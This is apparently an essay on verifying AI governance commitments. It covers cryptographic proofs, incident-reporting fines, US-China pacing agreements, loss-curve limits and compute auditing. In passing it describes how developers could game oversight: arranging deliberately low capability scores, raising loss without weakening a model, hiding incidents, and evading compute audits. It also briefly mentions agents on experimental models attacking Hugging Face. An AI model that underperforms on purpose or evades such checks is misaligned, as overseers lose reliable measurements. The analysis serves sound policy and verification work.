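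This advantage disappears for models that a company uses only internally. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November one scored well above the company's best public model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran on experimental models. A law could require a proof before a company gives a model internet access, but a regulator that doesn't know the model exists cannot notice that its proof is missing.

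Proofs of training will not be ready before mid-2029, so a regulator enforcing a rule on training runs above a threshold has to rely on declarations and penalties for false ones. Fines should work better here than against a company that switches a few answers, because a large training run leaves electricity bills and chip records, and many employees know about it.

The bigger risk is choosing the wrong threshold. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Even a flawless proof that a company stayed below 10²⁶ would not show that its model was harmless. A lower threshold would catch more of these models, but also more that pose little danger.

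A company cannot use cryptography to prove that it has concealed no incidents, because "nothing went wrong this month" is not a computation. Cryptographic logs can stop a company from deleting a record later, but they do not make it recognize an incident or record one.

Suppose reporting an incident honestly would cost a company €10 million in lost business. If the company hides the incident, it has a 20 percent chance of being caught, in which case it loses the €10 million and also pays a fine. The fine must exceed €40 million to make hiding the incident unprofitable on average. At the same odds, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million makes hiding unprofitable only for incidents that would cost less than $250,000 to report.

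Evaluators inside the company could raise the chance of discovery. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors already sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. If evaluators raised the chance of discovery to 80 percent, a fine of €2.5 million would be enough in the example.

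Evaluators cannot always share their evidence with the public. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluator METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment. A law could let evaluators show redacted evidence to a regulator, and require a cryptographic commitment to it so that nobody could alter it later without detection.

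A regulator cannot demand a proof about a danger nobody has thought of, so liability and broad legal duties have to cover it. The newsletter post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety.

Proofs can still help victims who cannot show which model was involved. If the provider has committed to its log and kept the weights, a court could order it years later to prove how it produced a particular answer. The court would then have to decide whether the harm was foreseeable, and it could wrongly blame a careful company for harm that seems obvious only in hindsight.

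### When nobody can impose a fine

No authority can fine both the United States and China the way a government can fine a company. Rival laboratories face a similar problem when no single law covers them all. The problem became urgent in 2026 because leading developers began to call for "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that this holds only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

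The more a rival could gain by cheating, the more likely verification must be to catch it. Suppose each of two rivals values mutual restraint at 3, a race at 1, racing alone at 4 and being left behind at 0. Without verification, both will race, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. Now suppose each has a probability *p* of discovering the other's cheating in time to start racing too. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*p* on average, so restraint is better if *p* is above one third. If racing alone were worth 10, *p* would have to be above about 78 percent.

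In an agreement between rivals, the penalty for cheating is that the other side resumes racing, rather than a fine. Cheating must therefore be detected quickly, because noticing a missing proof is useless once the cheater has won. False alarms are also dangerous. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that a false alarm ends the agreement, there is about a 40 percent chance that it collapses within ten years.

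Better verification has made agreements possible before. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which depended on new ways of checking them. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, likewise expect verification to expand what the two countries could agree on.

Countries can put pressure on each other without a common court. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to secure a mutual one. Throttling trade could also punish cheating, but it would hurt both economies. Laboratories in the same country could instead sign a contract under which each pays a deposit and loses it if it fails to provide a required proof. They would probably need the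 government's help, since Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult.

### Anthropic's plans for verifying a slowdown

Anthropic's plans rely mainly on people. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment, and accepted that checking other countries' compliance would be difficult. In November, he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. He also proposed laws that would require them, along with speed limits on AI that improves itself. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

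Cryptography has a smaller role. FlashProve could help show that certain chips serve only approved models, and Anthropic listed pacing rules among its possible uses. The company described the work as "intermediate progress" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, warns against relying mostly on this approach. It could support a pause in training, but an agreement that allows some training needs a way to verify the training itself, which is harder. An approved model could also spend its declared hours writing training data for its successor, and every proof of inference would still pass.

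A different proposal would limit pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve and listing three drawbacks.

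Loss doesn't measure the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability scale, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also easily raise a model's loss without weakening it. The limit could also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior.

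In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that developers could game the measure. They note that someone could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good, but they prefer other proposals.

Cryptographic proof works much better for showing that a model can do something than for showing that it cannot. *zkLLMPoT* already lets a company prove how well a committed model predicts an auditor's text. A company can't fake a high score on fresh questions, but it can easily arrange a low one, and cryptography can't prevent that.

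Counting computing power avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's allocation of computing and describes a plan for outside evaluators to monitor it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, have an independent auditor check the totals, and then move computing away from research that makes models more capable. In a shorter post, Larsen and Dean estimate that capping such research at 15 percent of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year.

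The two researchers acknowledge that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a company under a 15 percent cap on this research could exceed the cap by 40 percent. The auditor would also have to decide which research counts, because a proof cannot determine that.

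Between states, the evidence has to be reliable even if the government being inspected controls the data center. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that reports from trusted chips are probably not enough against such an adversary, and that outside measurements are likely to be more robust against some kinds of tampering. It also describes a proposal by Mauricio Baker of RAND to use proofs of memory erasure. An inspector could fill a chip's memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and then check that the chip has kept all the data by asking questions it could not otherwise answer in time.

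None of this is ready for a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that pausing training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would allow the data centers to reopen.
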